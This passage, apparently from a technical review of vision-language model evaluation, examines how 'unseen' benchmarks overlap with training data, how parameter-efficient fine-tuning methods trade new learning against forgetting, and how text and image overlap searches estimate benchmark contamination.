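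This reasoning is partly sound, because COCO captions don't contain the answers to CIRCO queries. But the comparison with the original COCO is too narrow, because the model also trained on other datasets. M-BEIR includes CIRR and FashionIQ, whose queries also combine a picture with a requested change. The model had therefore already trained on CIRCO's query format in those datasets and on images from the same source in COCO.

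The team was stricter elsewhere in the same paper. To choose data for an early training stage, it compared several kinds of data by testing the resulting models on COCO and Flickr30k. One candidate was a set of 100,000 images with long captions, which the team cut to 52,000 by removing the COCO images before using it. The team gives no reason, but the obvious one is to avoid training on images from a test dataset. That concern applies equally to the six datasets with asterisks.

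Scores in the paper suggest, but don't prove, that training on COCO may help on tests with COCO images. The results include CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, and UniIR-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on M-BEIR. The table shows how often each model ranked the right image first when given a caption.

| Test | Image source | CLIP | UniIR-CLIP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban-1K (long captions) | COCO | 52.8% | 75.0% | 22.2 |
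| ShareGPT4V (long captions) | SA-1B | 84.0% | 85.8% | 1.8 |
| Flickr30k (short captions) | Flickr | 67.3% | 78.7% | 11.4 |

Of the two tests with long captions, CLIP improved far more on Urban-1K, which uses COCO images, than on the ShareGPT4V test. However, it had less room to improve on the ShareGPT4V test, and it also gained a good deal on Flickr30k, which isn't built from COCO. Familiar images may explain part of the gain on Urban-1K, but probably not all of it.

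A caveat can get lost when later researchers reuse a set of tests, as happened with the retrieval model *TRACE*. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a newer Qwen model to reason in words about difficult queries before searching. Their training data also comes from M-BEIR, and they use the same tests. Their main text describes "13 unseen datasets strictly excluded from the training phase", but the supplement lists ten. Three of the ten are counted twice, once for finding images from text and once for finding text from images.

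The supplement also says that several of the datasets originate from COCO or FashionIQ, and it gives nearly the same justification as the LamRA paper, that the captions or query formats are distinct. The same six datasets again have asterisks in the main results. The asterisk originally warned that the images might be familiar, but here it stands for "domain shifts from training data", which implies that the test is especially hard. The datasets were "strictly excluded" as named collections, but their photographs may not have been, and neither paper's description of the datasets includes the number of test images that were also in the training data.

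TRACE, LamRA and UniIR-CLIP all trained on M-BEIR data, so familiar COCO images could have helped all three. A ranking among them is therefore fairly reliable, but a comparison with a model that had no such training is less reliable. In both papers, "unseen" also means only that a dataset was left out of the added retrieval training. The Qwen base models may have trained on it earlier.

### Degrees of novelty

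Many of these difficulties arise because a single word covers several kinds of novelty. It is more informative to ask how far a test goes beyond the training data, on a scale with five degrees:

1. **New item.** The model has not trained on this question or caption, though it may have trained on the picture.
2. **New image.** The picture was not in the training data, but others from the same collection were.
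3. **New image source.** The picture comes from a collection or website that supplied none of the training images.
4. **New dataset.** Other people wrote the questions and answers, under different instructions and with different habits.
5. **New task.** The model has to do a kind of thing that it did not practise in training.

The degrees are ordered roughly from the smallest step to the largest, but a test can meet a higher degree without meeting the lower ones. The answers in the next table are based on published training lists, so every "yes" means "as far as the lists show". The first row is a hypothetical model. For LamRA, only the added retrieval training counts.

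| Test and model | New item? | New image? | New image source? | New dataset? | New task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO caption matching, for a model trained only on VQAv2's training and validation data | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| VQAv2 test split, for LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | Probably | No | No | No |
| Urban-1K, for LamRA | Yes | Not known | No | Yes | No |
| CIRCO, for LamRA | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | No |
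| Flickr30k captions, for Qwen-VL-Chat | Yes | Not known | No | Yes | No |
| VizWiz, for LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MSRVTT-QA, for InstructBLIP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the dataset and the task are both new, but the model has trained on every image. The usual labels would group this test with LLaVA-1.5's evaluation on VizWiz, a dataset of photos taken by blind people. CIRCO's images are marked "probably" new because they come from an unlabeled part of COCO, whereas M-BEIR's COCO examples have captions. CIRCO is therefore a cleaner test on individual images than its asterisk suggests, though the model has trained on similar kinds of images and queries.

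It is hard to measure how much any one degree lowers a model's scores, because several usually change together. Liu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of a new task by training a second version of LamRA without three of M-BEIR's eight retrieval tasks and testing it on those three. Its average recall, the share of queries with a right answer among the top five results, was 50.9%, compared with 62.9% for the version trained on all eight tasks.

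The 12-point gap reflects more than the new tasks. The three withheld tasks are the only ones that use NIGHTS, OVEN and InfoSeek, so the datasets were new as well. These tasks also account for more than half of M-BEIR's training examples, so the second version had much less data to learn from. A cleaner experiment would keep the amount of training data fixed and make only one thing new at a time, such as the dataset or the task. Hayashi and colleagues' comparison of seen and unseen artwork images came close to this.

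## What fine-tuning does to scores on seen and unseen datasets

The choice of fine-tuning method greatly affects a model's score on a dataset that is new to it, but has much less effect on a dataset it has already trained on. The most detailed evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who fine-tuned four base models, including LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on seven datasets. They started each run from the base model, trained it for three passes on one dataset's training split, and scored it on the same dataset's test or validation split. They compared four parameter-efficient methods, each with the connector frozen and with it fully trainable.

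### How the four methods change a model

While LoRA corrects existing weight matrices, an adapter is a small network inserted into each layer of the language model. It takes a vector h from the layer, shrinks it to r numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function f, expands the result to its original length and adds it to h:

h + f(hW_down)W_up

Training changes only the two matrices W_down and W_up.

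IA3 learns three vectors per layer and multiplies signals in the model by them, number by number. Two of the vectors act on attention, the step in which each token gathers information from other tokens. One scales each token's key, which affects how much other tokens draw on it, and the other scales its value, which holds the information it passes on. The third vector scales signals in the layer's feed-forward part. IA3 can strengthen or weaken signals the model already computes, but it can't mix them in new ways.

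Prefix-tuning leaves the weights alone. The model processes the trainable vectors in front of the input like extra tokens.

The table gives the settings for LLaVA-1.5-7B and the share of the model's parameters that each method trains.

| Method | Size | Learning rate | Share trained, connector frozen | Share trained, connector included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Rank 128 | 0.0002 | 4.33% | 4.62% |
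| Adapter | r = 256 | 0.00005 | 2.77% | 3.06% |
| Prefix-tuning | 20 vectors | 0.00001 | 0.07% | 0.37% |
| IA3 | Fixed | 0.0002 | 0.009% | 0.31% |

The team chose the sizes by testing on ScienceQA, an unseen dataset. Settings that help a model learn a new dataset may not be the best ones for one it has already been trained on.

### New learning and retention

These are the scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the connector frozen. IconQA has two rows because the team treated its multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions as separate tasks.

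| Dataset | Label | LoRA | Adapter | IA3 | Prefix-tuning | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Unseen | 85.2 | 78.7 | 69.1 | 68.2 | 17.0 |
| VizWiz | Unseen | 64.7 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 59.0 | 10.5 |
| IconQA, multiple choice | Unseen | 89.9 | 83.5 | 55.2 | 73.0 | 34.7 |
| IconQA, blanks | Unseen | 85.5 | 77.7 | 41.9 | 46.8 | 43.6 |
| Flickr30k | Unseen | 85.6 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 91.5 | 14.3 |
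| OK-VQA | Seen | 56.3 | 59.4 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 4.8 |
| OCR-VQA | Seen | 68.2 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 68.6 | 3.1 |
| VQAv2 | Seen | 73.2 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 76.9 | 4.9 |

LoRA beat IA3 by almost 35 points on multiple-choice IconQA but trailed it by 5 on VQAv2. Training the connector as well nearly removed IA3's disadvantage on IconQA, raising its scores to 89.2 and 82.2, but lowered its VQAv2 score to 75.2. Training the connector lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's scores far more. With LoRA, its VQAv2 score fell from 75.7 to 63.3 and its OK-VQA score from 53.8 to 43.5.

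The amount of training data also matters mainly for unseen datasets. These scores are for LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA and a trainable connector.

| Dataset | Label | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IconQA, blanks | Unseen | 38.2 | 74.8 | 87.1 |
| ScienceQA | Unseen | 68.8 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| Flickr30k | Unseen | 89.4 | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| OCR-VQA | Seen | 64.2 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
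| VQAv2 | Seen | 74.5 | 72.3 | 72.4 |

More data also meant more updates. Three passes in batches of 128 take about 24 updates for 1,000 examples and about 235 for 10,000. The extra updates may therefore explain part of the improvement on IconQA. Unlike the other unseen datasets, Flickr30k had its highest score with the least data.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a dataset before testing it there, whether the dataset was labelled seen or unseen. The split therefore compares retention with new learning. It doesn't measure the effect of leaked test items, because neither label indicates whether the model trained on any. A model that had memorised half of the VQAv2 test questions could also have a high score there that changes little with fine-tuning.

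### Checking the summary against the scores

Zhou and colleagues conclude that LoRA and adapters perform best on all the unseen datasets, while IA3 and prefix-tuning perform best on OK-VQA and VQAv2. They add that having more trainable parameters helps a model adapt to unseen datasets, while having fewer preserves its performance on seen ones.

Much of this holds when the connector is frozen. LoRA has the highest ScienceQA score for all four base models, either LoRA or the adapter leads on both IconQA tasks, and IA3 always leads on VQAv2. But there are several exceptions:

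- On Flickr30k, LoRA trails prefix-tuning for both LLaVA models and ShareGPT4V, whether or not the connector is frozen.
- On VizWiz, prefix-tuning leads for LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL-Chat.
- On OK-VQA, the adapter and LoRA beat the other two methods for Qwen-VL-Chat with a frozen connector.
- On OCR-VQA, a seen dataset that the summary leaves out, LoRA leads for three of the four models with a frozen connector.

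The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain the results well either. With a trainable connector, IA3 and prefix-tuning train similar shares of LLaVA-1.5-7B's parameters, yet they score 82.2 and 50.9 on the IconQA blanks. Shrinking the adapter from r = 256 to r = 32 raised its OK-VQA score from 58.8 to 62.9, which fits this explanation, but cutting LoRA's rank from 128 to 16 made almost no difference.

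The learning rate had a much clearer effect on LoRA. LoRA scored 56.7 on OK-VQA at the main experiment's rate of 0.0002 and 62.9 at 0.00001, with the same number of parameters. The higher score matched IA3's best result. But the lower rate also cut LoRA's ScienceQA score from 86.0 to 74.0. The same method can therefore look good at learning new tasks or at retaining old ones depending on the size of its updates, and some of the differences between methods in the main experiment may be due to learning rate.

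The main results also come from one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The team repeated runs with three seeds only for ScienceQA and OK-VQA. For LLaVA-1.5-7B at the main settings, the standard deviation on ScienceQA was 0.9 points for LoRA and 1.9 for the adapter. IA3 with a trainable connector scored 60.5 on OK-VQA in the main results but averaged 62.7 over three seeds at the same learning rate. Chance could easily explain a lead of one or two points, though the gaps of 30 or 40 points on IconQA are far too large for that.

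### Why seen scores stay flat

The paper gives no scores for the base models before fine-tuning, so a flat score on a seen dataset has at least three possible explanations.

The model had already trained on these datasets, so it may have had little left to learn from another few thousand questions of the same kind. This fits the flat VQAv2 scores at different data sizes, but it doesn't explain why LoRA finished five points below IA3 on VQAv2. If there were nothing left to learn, both should have ended near the base model's score. LoRA probably made the model worse, unless IA3 produced gains that LoRA didn't.

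Forgetting could explain such a loss. Large updates made to fit the training questions may damage abilities that the test questions require, such as general knowledge for OK-VQA.

The third possibility is overfitting, in which the model learns peculiarities of the training questions that don't apply to new ones. Repeated training on the same dataset makes this more likely.

LoRA scores better on OK-VQA at a low learning rate, which fits both forgetting and overfitting, since smaller updates should reduce either. Scoring the model on its training questions and on unrelated tasks could help tell them apart. Overfitting would widen the gap between training and test scores, while forgetting would also lower scores on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues tracked the loss on training and evaluation data, but only for unseen datasets.

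Scores on seen datasets can also change with the number of training examples. With prefix-tuning, the VQAv2 score rose from 53.1 with 1,000 examples to 74.7 with 5,000 and 76.3 with 10,000. The vectors that prefix-tuning adds may disrupt the model at first, so that much of the later training only repairs the damage.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training on one unseen dataset helps on others. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for 12 passes on ScienceQA, VizWiz or multiple-choice IconQA. They then took the four checkpoints closest to the point of lowest evaluation loss and scored them on the other two datasets.

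| Method | Average on the other datasets, first checkpoint | Fourth checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| IA3 | 51.2 | 50.5 |
| LoRA | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| Prefix-tuning | 43.0 | 41.4 |

The team concludes that adapters generalise best, but the evidence for this is weak except in comparison with prefix-tuning. At the first checkpoint, the adapter scores highest in three of the six pairings of training and test datasets, and IA3 scores highest in the other three.

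All of these scores are far below those from direct training. LoRA scored 90.6 on multiple-choice IconQA after training on it, but about 34 after training on ScienceQA. In Song and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.4% on ScienceQA without ScienceQA training. Zhou's models scored between 33.9% and 61.5% on ScienceQA after training on IconQA or VizWiz. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the model and possibly different questions, but it suggests that training on one dataset left the model no better on another, and sometimes worse.

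The team also tested for hallucination, meaning statements about things that are not in the picture. They selected 100 Flickr30k images that LLaVA-1.5-7B had described without errors, fine-tuned the model on IconQA and had it describe the images again. On average over four checkpoints, 13.3 of the 100 descriptions contained hallucinations with the adapter, 16.0 with IA3, 16.8 with LoRA and 25.0 with prefix-tuning. These figures overstate the damage, because the team chose only images on which the original model had made no errors, and even an equally good model would probably make a few.

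Of the nine Flickr30k captions that this test's printed examples attribute to the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, seven are identical to a human reference caption and the other two are nearly identical. One reads "Man started jumping because the sprinklers were about to go off", an explanation that a model is unlikely to produce independently in exactly those words. Either the team printed reference captions by mistake, or the model had trained on them and Flickr30k was not unseen. A mistake seems more likely, because LLaVA-1.5's published training list doesn't include Flickr30k.

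### Does learning a new dataset damage old abilities?

The transfer test included no seen datasets, so it couldn't show whether fine-tuning on new data lowers scores on them. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Keeping Yourself is Important in Downstream Tuning Multimodal Large Language Model*. They fine-tuned two newer models on datasets including Flickr30k, IconQA and ScienceQA, then scored them on datasets that represented earlier knowledge, including OK-VQA, OCR-VQA and COCO captions. Fully tuning the language model caused heavy forgetting, while LoRA preserved much more of the earlier knowledge. Both methods overfitted on tasks with open-ended answers, which may be why LoRA did poorly on Flickr30k in the earlier study.

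In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report scores from before fine-tuning, which Zhou's study lacks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven datasets in sequence, starting with ScienceQA. One version used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the reference answers. Another used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers and learns from their rewards. For comparison, they trained a third model on all seven datasets at once with supervised fine-tuning.

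| Test | Before | All datasets at once | Supervised, in sequence | GRPO, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 90.5 | 95.2 | 76.1 | 93.0 |
| VizWiz | 45.5 | 64.5 | 46.8 | 51.8 |
| PathVQA (medical images) | 21.8 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 41.3 |
| MMMU (not in the training sequence) | 52.1 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 54.2 |

The score on ScienceQA, a familiar dataset, started at 90.5, so training could add little, whereas PathVQA had far more room to improve. But supervised training on the later datasets lowered the ScienceQA score well below its starting point.

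Lai and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage to the fact that its reward doesn't change the model when all the sampled answers to a question earn the same reward, whereas supervised training keeps pushing the model towards the reference answer. However, the supervised runs used a learning rate ten times as high, which could explain much of the difference. GRPO also learned far less from PathVQA. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* describes a similar trade-off with jigsaw puzzles, which supervised training taught faster but with more loss of earlier knowledge. Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting. In *Taming the Implicit*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that forgetting rose sharply when successive tasks differed strongly.

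The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the base model. In *MLLM-CTBench* (2025), when trained on a sequence of tasks, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost an average of 15.4 points on the earlier ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost only 6.4. Scores for the quality of the models' written reasoning fell less than those for their final answers.

### Smaller updates and better-placed ones

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* that a low learning rate can prevent most of this damage. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to pick the right label for ImageNet photographs from four options, then varied the images and the questions separately. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy from before fine-tuning.

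| Training | Learning rate | ImageNet accuracy | Same question, new kinds of image | New questions, new kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full language model | 0.00001 | 91.6% | −16.6 | −33.6 |
| Full language model | 0.000001 | 91.4% | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 91.1% | +0.5 | −3.0 |

(The paper labels the fourth column as new questions about familiar images, but the +1.1 matches the result it gives elsewhere for the same question about new images.)

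The lower rate prevented nearly all the forgetting, and the ImageNet score was only 0.2 points lower than with the higher rate. The result was similar for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which gained 26 points on ImageNet and lost 3.7 on new questions about new images. These results support the view that the learning rate caused some of LoRA's low scores on seen datasets in Zhou's study. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also found that lower rates reduce forgetting in language models.

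LoRA is a less dependable protection against forgetting. In a text-only experiment, *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found that when LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning, it also forgot about as much. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) reports a drop of over 50% on a model's first medical dataset after LoRA training on a second. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) trained models to predict which generated pictures people prefer. The models trained with LoRA kept only slightly more visual understanding than the fully fine-tuned ones, and they predicted preferences less well. LoRA's effect probably depends on the task and the learning rate.

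The effect of fine-tuning also depends on which parameters change. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught LLaVA-OneVision five skills in sequence, including counting and reading clocks, and tracked its scores on eight benchmarks left out of that training.

| Part trained | Average gain on the new skills | Change on the eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
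| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention matrices | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| All feed-forward matrices | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward matrices except the output matrix | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Image encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Connector | +2.3 | −1.3 |

The feed-forward part of each layer has three matrices of equal size. Freezing only the matrix that writes the feed-forward output back into the model cut the drop in score from 15.7 points to 2.1, and the model still learned almost as much. Huang and colleagues saw more forgetting when they trained the last layers of the language model than when they trained the first, and *Model-Dowser* (2026) also reports severe forgetting as fine-tuning extends to deeper layers.

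Training the connector, which Zhou and colleagues recommend for unseen datasets, can lower accuracy on both new and earlier datasets. *LoRASculpt* (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune a language model on IconQA. Compared with training the connector fully, freezing it raised accuracy on IconQA from 37.2% to 84.6% and average accuracy on earlier datasets from 5.1% to 50.8%. LoRA worked well with a trainable connector in Zhou and colleagues' LLaVA experiments, perhaps because the connector's learning rate was only a tenth of LoRA's.

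### Lost knowledge or changed habits

A lower score after fine-tuning doesn't always mean the model has lost knowledge. *SEFE* (2025) separates "essential" forgetting, the loss of knowledge, from "superficial" forgetting, in which the model answers in the wrong style. Rewriting a tenth of the training data in other question formats greatly reduced the superficial kind.

Zhu and colleagues found direct evidence of such habits. After they trained a model to count, it became more likely to use numbers in ordinary captions, such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". The stronger this bias, the more the model's scores fell on the eight benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.84). Some of the lost performance returned when they trained the model on a different skill without practice on the old tasks, which would be unlikely if the model had lost the knowledge.

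In Li and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned model had a habit of answering with the name of the object in the picture, even at the low learning rate. After fine-tuning, accuracy on new questions about ImageNet photographs, such as where an animal lives, fell from 53.4% to 43.0%. When the researchers replaced one wrong option with the object's name, the fine-tuned model's accuracy dropped to 5.6% because it usually chose the name. The original model scored 42.1% on the same altered questions. Mixing general instruction data into the training, up to half of the total, largely corrected the problem and lowered the ImageNet score by about one point.

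Steady scores can be misleading too. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) trained a model on eight tasks in sequence and found that it could keep giving the same answers to old questions while relying on different evidence. For example, a model might start relying on the wording of a question instead of the relevant part of the image. On a seen dataset, the model may already have learned which answers usually go with which questions, so its score could stay flat even if it used the image less.

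## Searching the training data for benchmark images and questions

Anyone who has a model's training data can run an overlap search, which compares a benchmark's questions and images with that data and flags close matches. The matches give evidence about individual test items, which labels based on dataset names can't provide. Researchers use these searches to measure contamination or to remove matching examples before training (decontamination).

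### Matching text

A text search usually looks for sequences of words that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. The program first standardizes both texts, for example by making everything lowercase. It then lists every sequence of a fixed length in the training data and checks which of the benchmark's sequences are on the list.

In *LMMs-Eval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared over 20 benchmarks with the training data of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, by looking for shared eight-word sequences. To avoid many meaningless matches from stock phrases, they ignored any sequence that occurred more than ten times in the training data, as well as sequences that overlapped too much with these. The search would therefore also miss a test question that had leaked into the training data a dozen times, even though repeated copies raise scores the most.

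Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *20/20 Vision Language Models*, measured how much of a benchmark item occurs in a training example. The team works at the data-curation company DatologyAI. If N(e) is the set of word sequences in the benchmark item and N(t) the set in the training example, the score is

C = |N(e) ∩ N(t)| / |N(e)|

The sequences are four words long, or three if the benchmark text has fewer than ten words. By default, a score of at least 0.8 counts as a text match. The formula divides only by the length of the benchmark item, so a training example that contains the whole item inside a long worked solution still scores 1. The team also joined each question to its answer, because a sequence that spans both is more distinctive than a stock question.

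The benchmark item "What is the title of the red book on the shelf? Moby Dick" has 13 words and therefore ten four-word sequences. A training example with the same question and the answer "Dracula" contains eight of the ten, so it scores 0.8 and counts as a match, though it is probably about a different picture. The paraphrase "Which title appears on the red book on the shelf? Moby Dick" contains only five, so the search misses it.

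### Matching images

Resizing or recompressing a picture changes its pixels, so a search for identical files would miss many copies. The usual method has four steps:

1. A neural network turns each image into a vector, called an embedding. Similar images should get similar vectors.
2. The program computes the cosine similarity of each benchmark vector u and each training vector v, which is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It equals 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.
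3. For each image, the program keeps the highest similarity it found.
4. It flags the image if that similarity reaches a chosen threshold.

The choice of network affects which images count as similar, so a similarity score of 0.9 from one network isn't equivalent to 0.9 from another. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP, which learned to match images with text, so two different photographs of similar scenes can score high. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) used a network designed to detect copies of an image, and Joshi and colleagues used DINOv2, a general image encoder.

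Zhang and colleagues found it hard to choose one cosine threshold that suited every dataset, so they treated images like text. They used a tokenizer to turn each image into a sequence of 32 tokens, then searched for benchmark and training images that shared eight consecutive tokens. They interpret such a match as an overlap of about a quarter of the image. The number eight is also a threshold, and requiring 16 consecutive tokens would produce fewer matches.

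### What a threshold does

A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more copies. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, each with its own image, and a training corpus of 24 million images contains one copy of each image. The figures below are invented to show the trade-off.

| Threshold | Copies found | Copies missed | False matches | Share of matches that are copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
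| Low | 980 | 20 | 24,000 | 4% |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 2,400 | 27% |
| High | 600 | 400 | 24 | 96% |

At the middle threshold, the search wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the images that aren't copies, but the corpus is so large that most of the matches are still false.

Wiedmann and colleagues chose a similarity threshold of 0.95 after inspecting examples by hand. Their search correctly matched photographs that differed only by a slight crop or a change in brightness. It also matched charts that shared a template but had different numbers, which scored just above 0.95, and missed hand drawings that scored just below. No single threshold could exclude these charts and still catch the drawings, because the charts scored higher.

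The better threshold depends on the purpose. A team cleaning its training data can usually tolerate false matches. At the middle threshold, it would lose 2,400 useful examples out of 24 million, which matters little unless they are concentrated in one kind of image, such as charts. If the team were estimating contamination, the same errors would make its estimate more than three times the true figure. Joshi and colleagues, who were cleaning data, preferred extra false matches to missed leaks, while Wiedmann and colleagues set their threshold to limit false matches.

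### What four searches found

| Search | Image match | Text match | Data searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 of 32 tokens in a row | 8 words in a row | LLaVA-NeXT training data | 0.1% to 69% of a benchmark, by image |
| Yang and colleagues | CLIP similarity above 0.9 | GPT-4 judges whether the caption gives the answer | Three public image-text datasets | Up to 84.46% of a benchmark's images; up to 33.13% with text |
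| Wiedmann and colleagues | Copy-detection similarity of at least 0.95 | None | Four open training mixtures | 1.02% to 3.05% of training images |
| Joshi and colleagues | DINOv2 similarity of at least 0.95 | At least 0.8 of the word sequences | One training corpus | 0.19% of training examples |

The LLaVA-NeXT search is the most useful for checking individual benchmarks, because it has separate figures for images and text. These are some of them:

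| Benchmark | Image overlap | Text overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (questions about charts) | 68.6% | 26.5% |
| VQAv2 | 46.2% | 2.9% |
| POPE (whether an object is in a photograph) | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 6.1% | 26.0% |
| Flickr30k | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| MMMU | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| ScienceQA | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high overlap to LLaVA-NeXT's training data, which includes the training splits of ChartQA and VQAv2. The figures don't show how many matches are actual test images. In ChartQA, the team found some identical images and others that only looked alike. Even the stricter copy-detection search matched different charts made from the same template, so look-alikes probably account for part of ChartQA's 68.6% overlap.

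POPE has high image overlap and no text overlap because it consists of new questions about COCO photographs. AI2D's questions resemble training questions, but most of its pictures are different. Zhang and colleagues caution that similar questions aren't necessarily contamination, though training on them may help a model.

The low figures for Flickr30k and ScienceQA fit the "unseen" label that Zhou and colleagues gave them, at least for LLaVA models.

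Yang and colleagues report much higher rates. They searched for images from SEED-Bench, MMBench and MME, three broad benchmarks with multiple-choice or yes/no questions, in three training datasets: 100 million image-text pairs from the web collection LAION, the smaller web collection CC3M, and COCO captions. The highest rate for any pairing of a benchmark with a training dataset was 84.46%, which isn't typical. The team chose a similarity threshold of 0.9 because image pairs above it looked very similar in pilot tests, but very similar photographs aren't always copies.

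For each matching pair, GPT-4 then judged whether the training image's caption was enough to answer the benchmark question. This test is much broader than a search for shared words, because a caption that mentions a dog is enough to answer "Is there a dog in the picture?" even if the question never leaked. Neither rate measures the contamination of a particular model, since the team searched public datasets that the model may not have used. Yang and colleagues argue that actual contamination could be worse, because developers train on far more than 100 million pairs. They used these findings to motivate a method for rewriting benchmark items.

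### A share of the benchmark or a share of the corpus

The 84.46% from 2024 is a share of a benchmark's images, while the 0.19% from 2026 is a share of a training corpus, so the difference between them does not show that contamination has almost disappeared.

In the example with 1,000 test items and 24 million training examples, suppose that 845 of the items each have one copy in the corpus. Then 84.5% of the benchmark is contaminated, but the copies make up only about 0.0035% of the corpus. Even if every test item had leaked once, a developer could remove all the copies by deleting about 0.004% of the data.

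A removal rate of 0.19% would mean discarding 45,600 examples from a corpus of this size. These could all be copies of the same ten test items (1% of the benchmark), or they could include about 46 copies of every item.

More generally, suppose that m of a benchmark's B items have matches, that each of these matches k training examples on average, and that no training example matches two items. In a corpus of T examples, the two rates are

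share of the benchmark = m / B

share of the corpus = mk / T = (m / B) × (kB / T)

A reader needs k to convert one rate into the other. Only the share of the benchmark can serve as c in the earlier formula for a contaminated score.

The published figures have the same problem. Joshi and colleagues report that 0.064% of their corpus matched MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical problems with pictures. That is roughly 6,400 of the approximately 10 million examples they started with. If they used the version of MathVista in *LMMs-Eval*, which has 1,000 items, these matches could cover every item several times or involve only a few items.

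The four teams' rates would not be comparable even if they used the same denominator, because the teams searched different data for different benchmarks and defined a match differently. The most reliable comparisons are between rates from the same search, such as those for the four open mixtures in *FineVision*.

### Scores after removing the matches

FineVision is a collection of 24 million training samples from over 200 public datasets. Wiedmann and colleagues searched it and three earlier training mixtures for images from 66 benchmarks. To estimate how much the matching images affected scores, they trained the same small, 460-million-parameter model on each mixture with and without those images. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, and the number of flagged images is calculated from the two columns before it.

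| Training mixture | Images | Flagged share | Flagged images, approx. | Score before removal | Drop after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | 61,000 | 38.9 | 2.8 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | 54,000 | 35.9 | 2.7 points |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | 124,000 | 44.6 | 3.7 points |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | 176,000 | 49.6 | 1.6 points |

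Removing the matches leaves the ranking unchanged, and FineVision's lead over Cambrian-7M grows from 5.0 to 7.1 points. This is good evidence that the detected matches don't explain why FineVision gives the best scores.

The drops are a less reliable measure of how much contamination had inflated the scores. The search ignored text, so the team also removed legitimate examples, such as new questions about a familiar picture and charts that only looked like test charts. Several of the 11 benchmarks involve charts or documents, and a model may do worse on them because it trained on fewer similar examples. Another run that removed the same number of similar but unmatched examples would help separate this effect from that of contamination. Any copies the search missed stayed in the data, which would make the drops understate the inflation. Contamination might also have a larger effect on a bigger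 model, since bigger models gained more from the same few copies in Bordt and colleagues' text-only experiments.

A higher contamination rate didn't always mean a larger drop. The Cauldron has the highest rate, but Cambrian-7M's score fell further. FineVision has the lowest rate and the smallest drop, yet it contains the most flagged images. Repetition may partly explain this. The standard training run had 20,000 steps, enough to go through FineVision slightly more than once. The same number of steps covers a smaller mixture many times, so the model would train on each leaked item more often.

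According to Wiedmann and colleagues, The Cauldron had the highest contamination rate even though its makers had already removed test material from it. The two teams may have checked for different benchmarks or used different methods. The label "decontaminated" therefore means little without a list of the benchmarks checked and a description of the search.

A seen dataset is still seen after decontamination. FineVision includes training data from AI2D, which is also one of the 11 test benchmarks. Removing pictures that match AI2D's test images reduces the model's exposure to test items, but the model can still train on the rest of AI2D and learn its style of question.

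The paper's abstract lists decontamination among the steps used to make FineVision, but the team left the matches in the released data. It did so because high similarity does not prove contamination, as the false matches between charts show. This keeps useful examples, but developers who rely on the abstract may unknowingly train on benchmark images. The team also released its search program and the embeddings of the benchmark images, so developers can remove the matches themselves.

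### When only the picture matches

Joshi and colleagues avoid many false matches by requiring both the image and the text to match. Datasets often reuse a picture with a new question, and the team considers such examples legitimate training data. A stock question such as "What is the title of this chart?" can also appear with thousands of unrelated charts. Both kinds of example stay in the corpus.

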